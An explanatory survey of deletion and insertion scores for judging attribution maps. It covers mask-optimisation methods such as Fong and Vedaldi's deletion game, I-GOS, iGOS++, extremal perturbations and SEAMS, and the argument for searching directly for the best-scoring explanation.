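# Attribution methods that optimise the deletion and insertion scores used to judge them

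## How deletion and insertion scores judge an explanation

Deletion and insertion scores measure how well an explanation of a neural network's output matches the network's behaviour. The explanation is usually an attribution map, which gives each feature of the input (a pixel, an image patch or a word) a number for how much it mattered to one output of the model, such as the probability of the class "goldfish". For the deletion score, an evaluator removes features from the input, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks how quickly the output falls. For the insertion score, the evaluator starts from a blank or blurred input, restores features in the same order, and tracks how quickly the output rises. Both scores began as a way to compare finished maps from rival methods. Some later methods search directly for the map that scores best, and their developers then report that score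 as evidence that the explanation is good.

Deletion and insertion scores are meant to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used to produce its output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes settings where faithfulness matters. A clinician may use an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and an unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to trust the model for the wrong reasons. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored.

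An explanation can look right to people without being faithful to the model. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that detects cows from the grass around them. A map that highlights the grass is then correct, although a person asked to mark the evidence would have drawn a box around the cow. Human judgement is therefore a poor check, and *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) points out that nobody has the model's true reasoning to compare with. Evaluators instead rely on the principle that changing an important feature should change the output a lot.

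### Removing a feature

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing its value. The rule for replacing it is called the removal operator. The expression $\omega(x,S)$ denotes the input $x$ with the features in the set $S$ kept and all the others replaced.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues the operators that 26 explanation methods use to remove features. The simplest replaces the removed features with zeros or another fixed value, such as grey. Others blur the region or use a generative model to fill it with plausible content that fits the rest of the image. Another family averages the model's output over many values of the missing features, drawn either from the data as a whole or only from cases consistent with the features still present.

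The choice of what replaces the removed pixels affects the result. Blurring leaves large, smooth shapes such as mountains in the picture, so Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove features. Flat colour can add features instead. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an evaluator restores an oval region on a plain canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon, although the oval is only an artefact of the mask. A photograph with scattered black pixels is also an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's output on it may be a poor guide to how the model handled the original photograph. Text is somewhat easier because an evaluator can simply delete a word. Zhou and Shah do this, but accept that it too can produce out-of-distribution inputs.

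### The two curves and their areas

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) described the deletion test for images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, calling it "region perturbation". They defined a heatmap as a list of image locations ordered from most to least relevant. Working down this list, they replaced one region of 9 by 9 pixels at a time with random values and recorded the classifier's score after each replacement. They did this for the first 100 regions, which make up 15.7 per cent of the image, repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance, and averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three data sets. The score fell most steeply with heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels.

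Three years later Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion scores under their present names. To state them exactly, let $f$ be the output to explain, let the input have $L$ features, and let $N$ be the set of all of them. Sort the features by the attribution map and call the set of the $k$ highest-ranked ones $T_k$. The deletion curve $d$ and the insertion curve $i$ have the values

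$$d_k = f(\omega(x, N \setminus T_k)), \qquad i_k = f(\omega(x, T_k)), \qquad k = 0, \dots, L.$$

The scores are the areas under these curves. Taken as plain averages over the $L+1$ points, following the convention of Samek and colleagues, they are

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} d_k, \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} i_k.$$

A low deletion score means that the output collapsed early. A high insertion score means that a few features were enough to bring it back. (Computing the area with the trapezoid rule changes the numbers but not which ranking comes out best, because all rankings share the same two end points.)

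RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the scores, runs thousands of randomly masked copies of an image through the model and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the output high. On ImageNet images, with the ResNet50 classifier, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. Grad-CAM, an established method that uses the network's gradients, had 0.123 and 0.677. The insertion test started from a blurred copy of the image, which avoids the sharp edges that can make the classifier predict a balloon and gave every method a higher score. The deletion test replaced removed pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so blurring would barely change the output.

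Scores are comparable only if they are computed under the same protocol. *MCIR* (2026), which compares curves from a full and a lightweight evaluation, holds the model, the test inputs, the replacement rule, the performance measure and the schedule of steps fixed, because otherwise a gap between two curves could come from the protocol rather than the attributions. Protocols vary between studies. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) stops after at most 15 per cent of the pixels to limit out-of-distribution effects, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stop at 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent.

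The versions for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models. Comprehensiveness is the output lost when the top-ranked words go. Sufficiency is the output still missing when only those words remain, so a low value is good. DeYoung and colleagues defined both for one fixed set of words, and then also averaged them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. Zhou and Shah average over every number of words from 0 to $L$, and in that form the link to the image scores is exact when both use the same operator:

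$$\mathrm{Comp} = f(x) - \mathrm{Del}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = f(x) - \mathrm{Ins}.$$

A result from DeYoung and colleagues shows that such scores can disagree with human judgement. On film reviews, they compared attention weights, which set how strongly a network draws on each word, with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. Attention agreed better with the words that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking agreement), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

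### Why a method can search for a good score

The size of the values in an attribution map does not affect either score, because only the sets $T_k$ enter the formulas. A map with the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 scores the same as one with 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38 if the features come in the same order. Zhou and Shah call such measures value-agnostic. An input with $L$ features therefore has at most $L!$ different scores, one for each possible ranking. A sentence of 19 words, the average length in the data set that Zhou and Shah used, has about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ rankings. That is too many to try one by one, but a search can find good rankings without trying them all.

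The explainer also has everything it needs to compute the score. The deletion procedure in Petsiuk and colleagues' appendix takes four inputs: the model, the image, the map and the number of pixels to remove per step. The procedure includes the removal operator and needs no human labels, second model or record of the model's reasoning. Gevaert and colleagues place deletion and insertion among the measures that can score any map for a given model, input and class, even if the software that made the map is unavailable. A method that can query the model on masked inputs can therefore run the complete test on any number of candidate maps and return the one with the best score.

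### Insertion as deletion in reverse

With a single removal operator, insertion in one order is the same calculation as deletion in the opposite order. Suppose an evaluator has restored the top $k$ features on a blank canvas. The $L-k$ lowest-ranked features are still missing. Another evaluator, who starts from the full input and deletes from the bottom of the ranking upwards, arrives at the identical input after $L-k$ steps. If $\pi$ is a ranking and $\bar\pi$ its reverse, then

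$$i_k(\pi) = d_{L-k}(\bar\pi), \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \mathrm{Ins}(\pi) = \mathrm{Del}(\bar\pi).$$

Gevaert and colleagues base their definition of insertion on this fact, and Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, derive an equivalent relation for their own versions of the curves. The equality fails if deletion and insertion use different operators, as they do in the RISE protocol, and Møller and colleagues note that different operators are typical. It also fails if the evaluator cuts both curves short, because the first 15 per cent of an insertion curve matches the last 15 per cent of the reversed deletion curve, not the first.

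A ranking may do well on one score but not the other. Deletion starts from the original image and stays close to it in the early steps, whereas insertion starts from a canvas far from that image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for this reason, and reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. The paper's attribution method scored best on deletion, while RISE scored best on insertion.

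### An example with three features

The whole test fits into a model with three input features. A and B are redundant, like "great" and "superb" in a film review, and either one does the work of both. C is separate, weaker evidence. The model's output depends on which features are present:

| Features present | A, B, C | B, C | A, C | A, B | A | B | C | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
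| Output | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A simple explainer removes one feature at a time from the full input. Removing either A or B leaves the output at 0.9, because the other is still there, while removing C lowers it to 0.7. The explainer ranks C first and ties A and B at zero, so one possible order is C, A, B. Zhou and Shah illustrate this weakness with a review that contains several words of praise, where removing any one of them changes nothing. Deleting in the order C, A, B produces the outputs 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, and the deletion score is their average, 0.60.

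Six rankings are few enough to try them all. Since A and B are interchangeable, they fall into three pairs:

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or B, A, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C, A, B or C, B, A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.525 |
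| A, C, B or B, C, A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.65 |

The search for the lowest deletion score returns A, B, C, at 0.525. Removing A does not change the output, but removing B then takes away the remaining copy of the main evidence, and the output falls to 0.2. This order arguably describes the model better than C, A, B, since A alone supports an output of 0.7 and C alone only 0.2. However, the choice to rank A above B is arbitrary, because B, A, C would have scored the same, and readers cannot tell this from the finished map.

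A search for the highest insertion score returns a different ranking, A, C, B, which scores 0.65. Once A is in place, B adds nothing, so C should come next. This ranking also scores 0.65 on deletion, the worst of the six. The two scores are equal because reversing A, C, B gives B, C, A, which is the same ranking with the interchangeable features A and B swapped. Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent when they can put a pair of explanations in opposite order, as deletion and insertion do for A, B, C and A, C, B. Zhou and Shah combine their two measures by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness, which equals the insertion score minus the deletion score when both use the same operator. A, B, C then ranks first with 0.075, against 0 for A, C, B and −0.075 for C, A, B. This result depends on a further choice about how to weigh the two tests.

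Samek and colleagues reported that layer-wise relevance propagation had won their comparison, and stressed that the test gave it no artificial advantage because the method and the test rested on independent principles. The ranking A, B, C in the example lacks this independence, because the search picked it for having the lowest deletion score. The score is still accurate, and no other ranking of the three features does better on this model. But it is unclear what a good score shows about a method that found its ranking by this search.

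## Mask methods that search for the decisive region

A photograph has too many pixels for a program to try every ranking of them, so many search methods look for a mask, whose values can change a little at a time. If the model is a neural network, a program can compute how a slight change to each mask value would affect the output, and adjust all the values together. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) introduced a method of this kind that many later ones extend.

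### The deletion game and the preservation game

Let $m_u$ be the mask's value at pixel $u$, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it, and let $\omega(x,m)$ be the image that the removal operator produces from image $x$ and mask $m$. If the operator uses a flat colour $\mu$, pixel $u$ becomes $m_u x_u + (1-m_u)\mu$. Fong and Vedaldi also tried random noise and blur as replacements.

Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest removal that makes the model's score for the class collapse:

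$$\min_m \; f(\omega(x,m)) + \lambda \sum_u (1-m_u).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the price of removing a pixel. In the "preservation game" the search looks for the smallest part of the image that is enough to keep the score high, and $\lambda$ is the price of keeping a pixel:

$$\max_m \; f(\omega(x,m)) - \lambda \sum_u m_u.$$

In the three-feature model from the previous section, where A and B are redundant and C is weaker evidence, the best mask depends on the game and on a penalty that somebody has to choose. Suppose that the mask can only keep or remove a whole feature. The deletion game penalises each feature removed. If the penalty is between 0.1 and 0.35, the best mask removes A and B together, because the output stays high while either of them remains. At a lower penalty it removes all three features, and at a higher penalty it removes none. The preservation game penalises each feature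 kept. The best mask then keeps C and one of A and B if the penalty is below 0.2, and only A or B if the penalty is between 0.2 and 0.6.

Neither game computes the deletion or insertion score, because its objective uses one masked image, whereas the scores average the output over every stage of removal or restoration. To score a mask, an evaluator must first sort the pixels by their mask values. Still, a small mask that destroys the class score places near the top of that ranking the pixels that should be removed early for a low deletion score. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2020) describes Fong and Vedaldi's method as optimising the deletion score directly.

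Fong and Vedaldi solve both games by gradient descent. For the deletion game, they start with a disc in the middle of the image, just large enough that blurring it removes 99 per cent of the class score. The program calculates how a small change in each mask value would affect the objective, moves all the values a step in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats this 300 times. Because this is a local search, it can stop at a mask that no small change would improve, even though a quite different mask would do better.

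### Artefacts and how to prevent them

The plain deletion game often produced masks that made no sense as explanations. For a photograph of a cup, the search found a mask that added structured swirls along the rim, and the classifier no longer recognised the image. This happened even though the search jointly used three removal operators (flat colour, noise and blur). In another photograph, where the object to remove was a pole, a search using only flat colour left the pole in place and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky.

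Fong and Vedaldi explain both cases by out-of-distribution inputs that cause a classifier to produce nonsensical outputs. Such inputs would almost never occur in normal use, but a search that only minimises the class score is strongly biased towards them. The artefacts reveal something about the network, but they don't explain how it classified the original photograph, which is what Fong and Vedaldi wanted to know.

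They dealt with the problem in several ways. They made blur the standard operator, because flat colour and noise create sharp contrasts that make artefacts easier to produce. They shifted the image and the mask against each other by a few random pixels at each step, so that a pattern which works only in one exact position gains little. They added a total-variation penalty, which charges the mask for differences between neighbouring pixels and so makes speckles and thin lines expensive. And the search set only a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values, which the program then enlarged and smoothed to the size of the image. That leaves 784 numbers to choose instead of about 50,000. The full objective is

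$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \sum_u (1-m_u) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m_u \rVert^{\beta} + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f(\omega(x_\tau,m))\big],$$

where $\nabla m_u$ is the change in the mask around pixel $u$, the exponent $\beta$ is usually 3, and $x_\tau$ is the image shifted by $\tau$.

All of these restrictions move the objective away from the raw deletion score, which has no smoothness term and no average over shifts. If marks in the sky lower the output faster than removing the pole does, a ranking that starts with the marks gets a better deletion score. The search is restricted to masks that its designers regard as natural, which may exclude the mask with the best score.

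Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to produce useful maps for very small objects, and attributed this to two of the restrictions, the penalties on size and roughness. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, reran the method on a standard image classifier with blur radii of 5, 10 and 30 and with 10 to 450 iterations, and found that the maps for a single image could change greatly. A different random seed could also change the result. Accuracy scores averaged over a whole data set, including deletion and insertion, did not reflect this instability, so a method can score well on average and still produce quite different maps for the same image.

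### How Fong and Vedaldi judged their masks

Fong and Vedaldi searched for masks that suppress the class score, then used that suppression as their main quantitative measure of success. They report that their masks are "better on this metric" than other methods' maps. In a picture of a truck, blurring a box placed according to their mask sharply reduced the truck score. A rival method, contrastive excitation backprop, had highlighted the back bumper, and blurring a box there raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850.

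To compare the methods systematically, they cut off each method's map at a series of thresholds, drew the tightest box around what remained, blurred the box and recorded the class score. Their own maps gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels of suppression they report (80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent). A blurred rectangle lacks the fine structure of a mask, so swirls and speckles cannot explain this result. But the test used the same blur, class score and network (GoogLeNet) as the search.

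In another check, less closely tied to the search objective, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed their masks again, made them binary, and used them to perturb 5,000 ImageNet images with flat colour, noise and blur. The class score fell quickly under all three, although the search had used only blur. This is good evidence that the masks had found regions that mattered and not just weaknesses of the network under blur. The check did not include rival methods, so it does not show that the masks transfer better than other maps.

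The masks did much less well in the pointing game, a test that does not involve removal. A method scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on the object named by the label. On about 20,000 images from the COCO data set, the masks scored 37.49 per cent, against 50.95 for the best method, contrastive excitation backprop, and 27.93 for always pointing at the centre. The much simpler method of sliding a blurred disc over the image and recording the drop in output scored 45.41. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do well, because the deletion game may pick out a small part of the object or a misleading cue outside it. For the class "chocolate sauce", for example, the mask highlighted a spoon, and blurring by hand confirmed that the spoon affected the classifier's output more than the jar of sauce did. The pointing game would count that map as a miss, so a mediocre score does not prove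 that the masks are unfaithful.

### A network that draws the masks

Dabkowski and Gal worked on the same problem in parallel. Their 2017 paper, *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, distinguishes the smallest region that is sufficient for a confident classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In a picture of several seals, the smallest sufficient region showed parts of one seal's face with its whiskers, and the classifier was still over 90 per cent confident. The smallest region whose removal prevented a confident classification was much larger, because it had to include the evidence for all the seals.

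Dabkowski and Gal wanted a single mask that did well in both respects, so they combined the two games:

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(m) - \log f(\omega(x,m)) + \lambda_3 f(\omega(x,1-m))^{\lambda_4}.$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation of the mask and $\mathrm{AV}$ is its average value, so these two terms favour smooth, small masks. The third term is low if the classifier recognises the class from the kept region, and the fourth is low if it fails to recognise the class from the rest of the image.

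Like Fong and Vedaldi, Dabkowski and Gal encountered this kind of artefact. One of their masks changed a photograph of a tabby cat so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, but the classifier no longer recognised the cat. They call this an adversarial mask, after adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Such a mask lowers the class score very effectively but does not show where the cat is.

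As part of their answer, they stopped optimising a mask for each image and instead trained a second network on 250,000 images to draw masks that minimise the objective. The network can process more than a hundred images per second, and because its way of drawing masks has to work across many images, tricks specific to one photograph are harder to learn. They concede that it could in theory still learn to draw adversarial masks. To make this less likely, they varied the replacement at random during training, using a strong blur half of the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise, so the network could not adapt to one removal operator. This approach moves the result even further from the best score for a single image, because it doesn't search for the best mask for that image.

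Dabkowski and Gal also designed their evaluation with artefacts in mind. They drew the tightest rectangle around the highlighted region, cut it out, enlarged it to the input size and gave it to the classifier. If $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ the probability of the class, their measure is

$$s = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p,$$

and lower is better. A crop contains no masked pixels, so a pattern in the mask cannot help. With GoogLeNet, the learned masks scored 0.318, against 0.415 for excitation backprop and 0.284 for boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The boxes around the learned masks also missed the labelled object in fewer cases than Fong and Vedaldi's masks did (36.9 against 43.1 per cent). The crop measure still rewards what the training objective asked for, a small region with a high class probability, though it changes how the rest of the image disappears.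 It also ignores how a map ranks the pixels inside the rectangle, which is most of what deletion and insertion scores test.

### Masks of a fixed area

The objective from 2017 adds up a class score, a size and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and nothing in the method decides between them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed this trade-off by fixing the area in advance. For a share $a$ of the $L$ pixels, they look for

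$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \sum_u m_u = aL} f(\omega(x,m)),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks.

Gradient descent cannot easily enforce an exact area, so the method uses a penalty. It sorts the $L$ mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a target list whose first $(1-a)L$ entries are 0 and last $aL$ entries are 1, where $a$ is the required share of pixels. The penalty is the squared distance between the two lists, which is zero only if exactly that share of pixels is 1 and the rest are 0. The penalty's weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the search, so that the final mask meets the constraint almost exactly.

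Fong and colleagues keep the mask smooth by giving each pixel the highest value it receives from any nearby point of a coarse mask, where a point's influence fades with distance. The mask therefore cannot change faster than the fading rule allows. A pixel with the value 1 keeps it, whereas ordinary blurring would lower the mask's peaks and partly remove pixels meant to stay fully visible. The removal operator is again blur.

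They ran this search separately for six areas, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the image. The explanation is the smallest mask that brings the output up to a threshold $f_0$, which they set to the output on the whole image:

$$a^* = \min\{a : f(\omega(x,m_a)) \ge f_0\}.$$

They call this mask an extremal perturbation, and claim that any smaller mask would leave the output below the threshold. If that were true, this one mask would show how the model responds to all smaller masks, which is much more than a typical heatmap shows.

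The claim follows from the definitions only if each $m_a$ is the best mask of its area, which the procedure does not guarantee. It starts from a mask that keeps everything and takes 1,600 steps of gradient descent, which can end in a local optimum. It also skips the areas in between, so if the 10 per cent mask fails and the 20 per cent mask succeeds, a mask of 13 per cent might have been enough. The search covers only smooth masks, while the claim is about all masks. The swirls and speckles of 2017 suggest that rough masks could reach the threshold with fewer pixels. The method can support only the weaker claim that the search found no smooth mask that was sufficient at the smaller areas it tried.

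The paper's main evaluation does not include deletion or insertion scores. Fong and colleagues compared the masks with other maps by eye, and confirmed that the masks changed when they randomised the network's weights, as an explanation of the network should. In the pointing game, their method had the highest accuracy in one of four combinations of data set and network (88.0 per cent on PASCAL VOC with the VGG16 classifier). Grad-CAM or contrastive excitation backprop was the most accurate in the other three. They also found that the output rose with the area of the mask, up to $a^*$, for 98.45 per cent of ImageNet images. A search that often got stuck on poor masks would probably break this pattern more often, so the result gives some support to the masks but does not show that they are the best ones.

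### I-GOS and iGOS++

Qi and colleagues reasoned that if a good heatmap is one that does well on the deletion and insertion scores, "a natural idea would be to directly optimize them". Their method, I-GOS, keeps the deletion game with its penalties on size and roughness, but changes how the search proceeds.

An ordinary gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current mask and can lead into a local optimum. But the designers of a deletion method know roughly where the class score is lowest, namely at the fully blurred image. I-GOS therefore calculates the gradient at a series of points between the current mask and the empty mask, and follows the average:

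$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial f\big(\omega(x, \tfrac{s}{S}m)\big)}{\partial m},$$

usually with $S=20$. This average, called an integrated gradient, replaces the gradient of the class score only. The penalties keep their ordinary gradients and hold the search back from blurring the whole image. A separate procedure chooses the length of each step. I-GOS needed about 13 steps and 6 seconds for an image, against 17 seconds for Fong and Vedaldi's method, at a mask resolution of 224 by 224.

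The new direction found better solutions to the same problem. With identical penalties and a 28 by 28 mask, I-GOS reached a total objective of 0.224, compared with 0.335 for Fong and Vedaldi's procedure (lower is better). I-GOS also reached a lower objective at the two other settings that Qi and colleagues tried. Plain gradient descent had therefore been stopping well short of the optimum, though Qi and colleagues add that I-GOS sometimes gets stuck too.

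On 5,000 ImageNet images, I-GOS beat every rival on both scores at every resolution compared. With the VGG19 classifier and full-resolution masks, it had a deletion score of 0.034 and an insertion score of 0.525. Fong and Vedaldi's method had 0.048 and 0.416, and RISE had 0.108 and 0.514. The I-GOS search and the test both replaced removed pixels with the same heavily blurred image. Qi and colleagues tested all the methods with this replacement, but I-GOS, unlike RISE, had optimised its masks against it.

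They also worried about adversarial masks, and used the insertion score to detect them. A mask can lower the output by damaging an important feature without covering all of it. If the evaluator then restores only the highlighted pixels, the classifier has little to recognise, and the insertion score is low. Qi and colleagues took over the blur, the total-variation penalty and the option of a coarse mask from Fong and Vedaldi, and added random noise to the image at each point where they calculated a gradient. They then switched off the penalty and the noise in turn, with the following results for VGG19:

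| Version of I-GOS | Deletion, 224×224 mask | Insertion, 224×224 mask | Deletion, 28×28 mask | Insertion, 28×28 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0336 | 0.5246 | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |
| Without total-variation penalty | 0.0308 | 0.3712 | 0.0841 | 0.5181 |
| Without noise | 0.0559 | 0.4194 | 0.0872 | 0.5634 |

Without the penalty, the deletion score improved at both resolutions while the insertion score fell, at full resolution by almost a third. Someone who looked only at deletion would conclude that the penalty makes the explanations worse. The coarse mask has a similar price: the full method's deletion score is much better at 224 by 224 than at 28 by 28, and its insertion score is lower. (Part of this gap comes from the test, which removes and restores larger blocks when the mask is coarse.)

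Removing the noise, by contrast, made both scores worse at full resolution, so a restriction can also help an imperfect search find a better mask. In a picture of a daddy longlegs, the map made without noise highlighted only small pieces of each leg. Qi and colleagues suspect that breaking the legs was enough to confuse the network. With noise, the map showed the entire legs.

The restrictions did not always work. Qi and colleagues show a case where the insertion curve stayed flat until the evaluator had restored almost all the pixels. They found that optimisation usually does poorly when the classifier is wrong or has very low confidence in its prediction. The same group's later review of its own work, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), is more critical and reports that I-GOS tends to find adversarial masks, especially at high resolution.

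Their response was a successor, *iGOS++* (2020), which optimises the insertion score as well as the deletion score. Removing the highlighted pixels has to lower the output, and restoring only those pixels has to raise it. The new method also has a different smoothness penalty:

$$\sum_u e^{-\nabla x_u^2/\sigma^2}\,\lVert \nabla m_u \rVert^{\beta}.$$

The first factor is close to 1 where neighbouring pixels of the image have similar colours, and close to 0 at a strong edge. The penalty for changes in the mask is therefore small along the outline of an object and larger within a uniform part such as a leg. According to the group's review, these changes to the method raised the insertion score from 59 to 72 per cent at resolutions of both 28 by 28 and 224 by 224, and the sharper maps helped the group find a fault in a chest X-ray classifier. Qi and colleagues could treat a good insertion score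 as a sign that a mask was not adversarial because I-GOS did not optimise for it. iGOS++ does optimise for it, so a good insertion score is weaker evidence that its masks are not adversarial.

### Whether the masks are the smallest possible

Beam search can test how close optimised masks come to the smallest sufficient region. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet images into 49 patches and looked for the smallest set of patches that keeps at least 90 per cent of the classifier's confidence. Their beam search built up several sets in parallel, adding one patch at a time and keeping the sets with the highest class score. With at most 10 patches, it found a sufficient region for about 80 per cent of the images, compared with only about 50 per cent for the maps from I-GOS and Grad-CAM.

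For roughly three in ten images, a region of that size existed but the optimised map missed it. The experiment did not include extremal perturbations, and 49 patches represent an image very coarsely. But it shows that a mask found by gradient descent can be much larger than the minimum, a possibility that Fong and colleagues' claim leaves out.

Shitole and colleagues also found that the smallest sufficient region is often not unique. A classifier may recognise a goldfinch confidently from any of several separate parts of a photograph. In a later review, the group reported that about 30 per cent of images have more than one such region, if two regions may share one patch. A mask search returns only one of them, and the choice can be as arbitrary as that between A and B in the three-feature example.

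### Newer mask methods

Mask optimisation has since spread beyond image classifiers, and its designers still add restrictions against artefacts. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) extends it to text with a new objective and penalties. The paper justifies the penalties as earlier work did, because optimisation quickly leads to out-of-distribution inputs. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) keeps the total-variation penalty and adds a term that requires the classifier to make the same prediction when the area outside the mask is filled with random content.

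Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, combine several of these ideas in a version of the preservation game called SEAMS. It replaces the removed pixels with a mixture of a blurred copy of the image and a distractor, which is a warped, flipped and recoloured copy. It also crops, shifts and rotates the resulting picture at random before passing it to the model. It aims to match the original output rather than maximise it. This takes it further from the raw insertion score, which rewards a mask for pushing the output above its original level. Extremal perturbations can do that. In one example from Fong and colleagues, 15 per cent of a picture of a porcupine scored higher than the whole picture.

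Despite these restrictions, SEAMS did better than the older mask methods on a standard removal test. Trędowicz and colleagues removed pixels from the least to the most important and replaced them with the average colour, which amounts to the insertion test in reverse. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, the area under the curve was 68.1 for SEAMS, 59.3 for iGOS++ and 55.7 for extremal perturbations (higher is better). DAVE, which uses gradients and does not search for a mask, scored 61.9, so optimising a mask did not guarantee a better result. On a second transformer, however, iGOS++ scored higher than DAVE.

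In a further test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top 10 per cent of the pixels and estimated the rest from them, using a method meant to keep the picture close to the training data. The class probability was 74.2 per cent with SEAMS, 56.4 with DAVE and 42.8 with iGOS++. They caution that a SEAMS mask is sufficient only together with the blur and distractor that filled the rest of the picture during the search. A longer search did not help on this test. SEAMS reached 74.2 and 76.3 per cent on the two transformers with the 500 optimisation steps used in the main comparison, and 79.6 per cent with only 50.

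## The case for taking the best-scoring explanation as the right one

The mask methods restrict how they optimise deletion and insertion scores, because their designers expect an unrestricted search to produce artefacts. There is a serious argument for removing those restrictions. Anyone who reports a deletion or insertion score as evidence of quality already accepts that a better score means a better explanation. If so, the best explanation is the one with the best score, and the sensible way to find it is to search for it directly.

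Zhou and Shah make this argument most fully. Researchers usually choose a notion of importance, such as how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a word, build a method that computes it, and then show that the method beats older ones on a score. Zhou and Shah ask why a researcher who trusts the score should not optimise it directly. Their argument applies to anyone who uses the score, so they do not need to prove that the score is right. If comprehensiveness measures the quality of an explanation, a ranking with higher comprehensiveness is better, whatever method produced it. Otherwise, comprehensiveness is also poor evidence for LIME, RISE or any other method that has beaten others on it.

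### Measures with a known winner

Let $Q(x,e)$ be a measure of how good the explanation $e$ is for the input $x$, with higher values being better. In Zhou and Shah's definition, an explanation $e^*$ solves the measure for this input if

$$Q(x,e^*) \ge Q(x,e) \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathbb{R}^L,$$

which means that no other way of assigning numbers to the $L$ words scores higher. They call measures such as comprehensiveness solvable because an explainer can compute them from the model and the input alone, and can therefore look for $e^*$.

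For two existing measures, nobody even has to look. One of them checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. The other removes each word on its own, records how far the output falls, and calculates the rank correlation between these falls and the values in the explanation. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion, one of the oldest explanation methods, solves both. Occlusion gives each word the fall in output that follows when that word alone is missing, so its rank correlation is 1 by construction. Its top-ranked word is also the one whose removal lowers the output most. If removing any single word changes the decision between two classes, removing that word does. (With three or more classes this need not hold, because a large fall may spread over several rival classes while a smaller one lifts a single rival to the top.)

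If these two measures were the standard of quality, there would therefore be no reason to use any method but occlusion. Few people would accept that, because occlusion overlooks redundant evidence. In the three-feature model from the first section, occlusion ranks C first even though C is the weakest evidence, and its rank correlation is still perfect.

Zhou and Shah blame the measures for this, not the practice of optimising them. They prefer comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also test inputs with several words missing, and treat the wide use of these two scores as a rough sign of quality. Popularity is weak evidence for a measure, but it is enough for their argument, which is addressed to people who already use these scores.

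### Building the best ranking from the top

Zhou and Shah search for the ranking with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. This combined score is the average gap between the insertion and deletion curves:

$$\mathrm{Comp} - \mathrm{Suff} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}(i_k - d_k).$$

The term for $k$ depends only on the $k$ top-ranked words, so a program can build a ranking from the top and compute at every step how much the words placed so far contribute to the final score. This allows a beam search, which Shitole and colleagues used to find small sufficient regions in images. The program tries every word in first place, extends each partial ranking with every possible second word, and keeps the 100 with the highest scores so far. It repeats this until every word has a place. For a sentence of 19 words, it compares only about 15,700 partial rankings. A final step shifts all the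 values by the same amount, chosen to give negative values to as many as possible of the words that count against the prediction.

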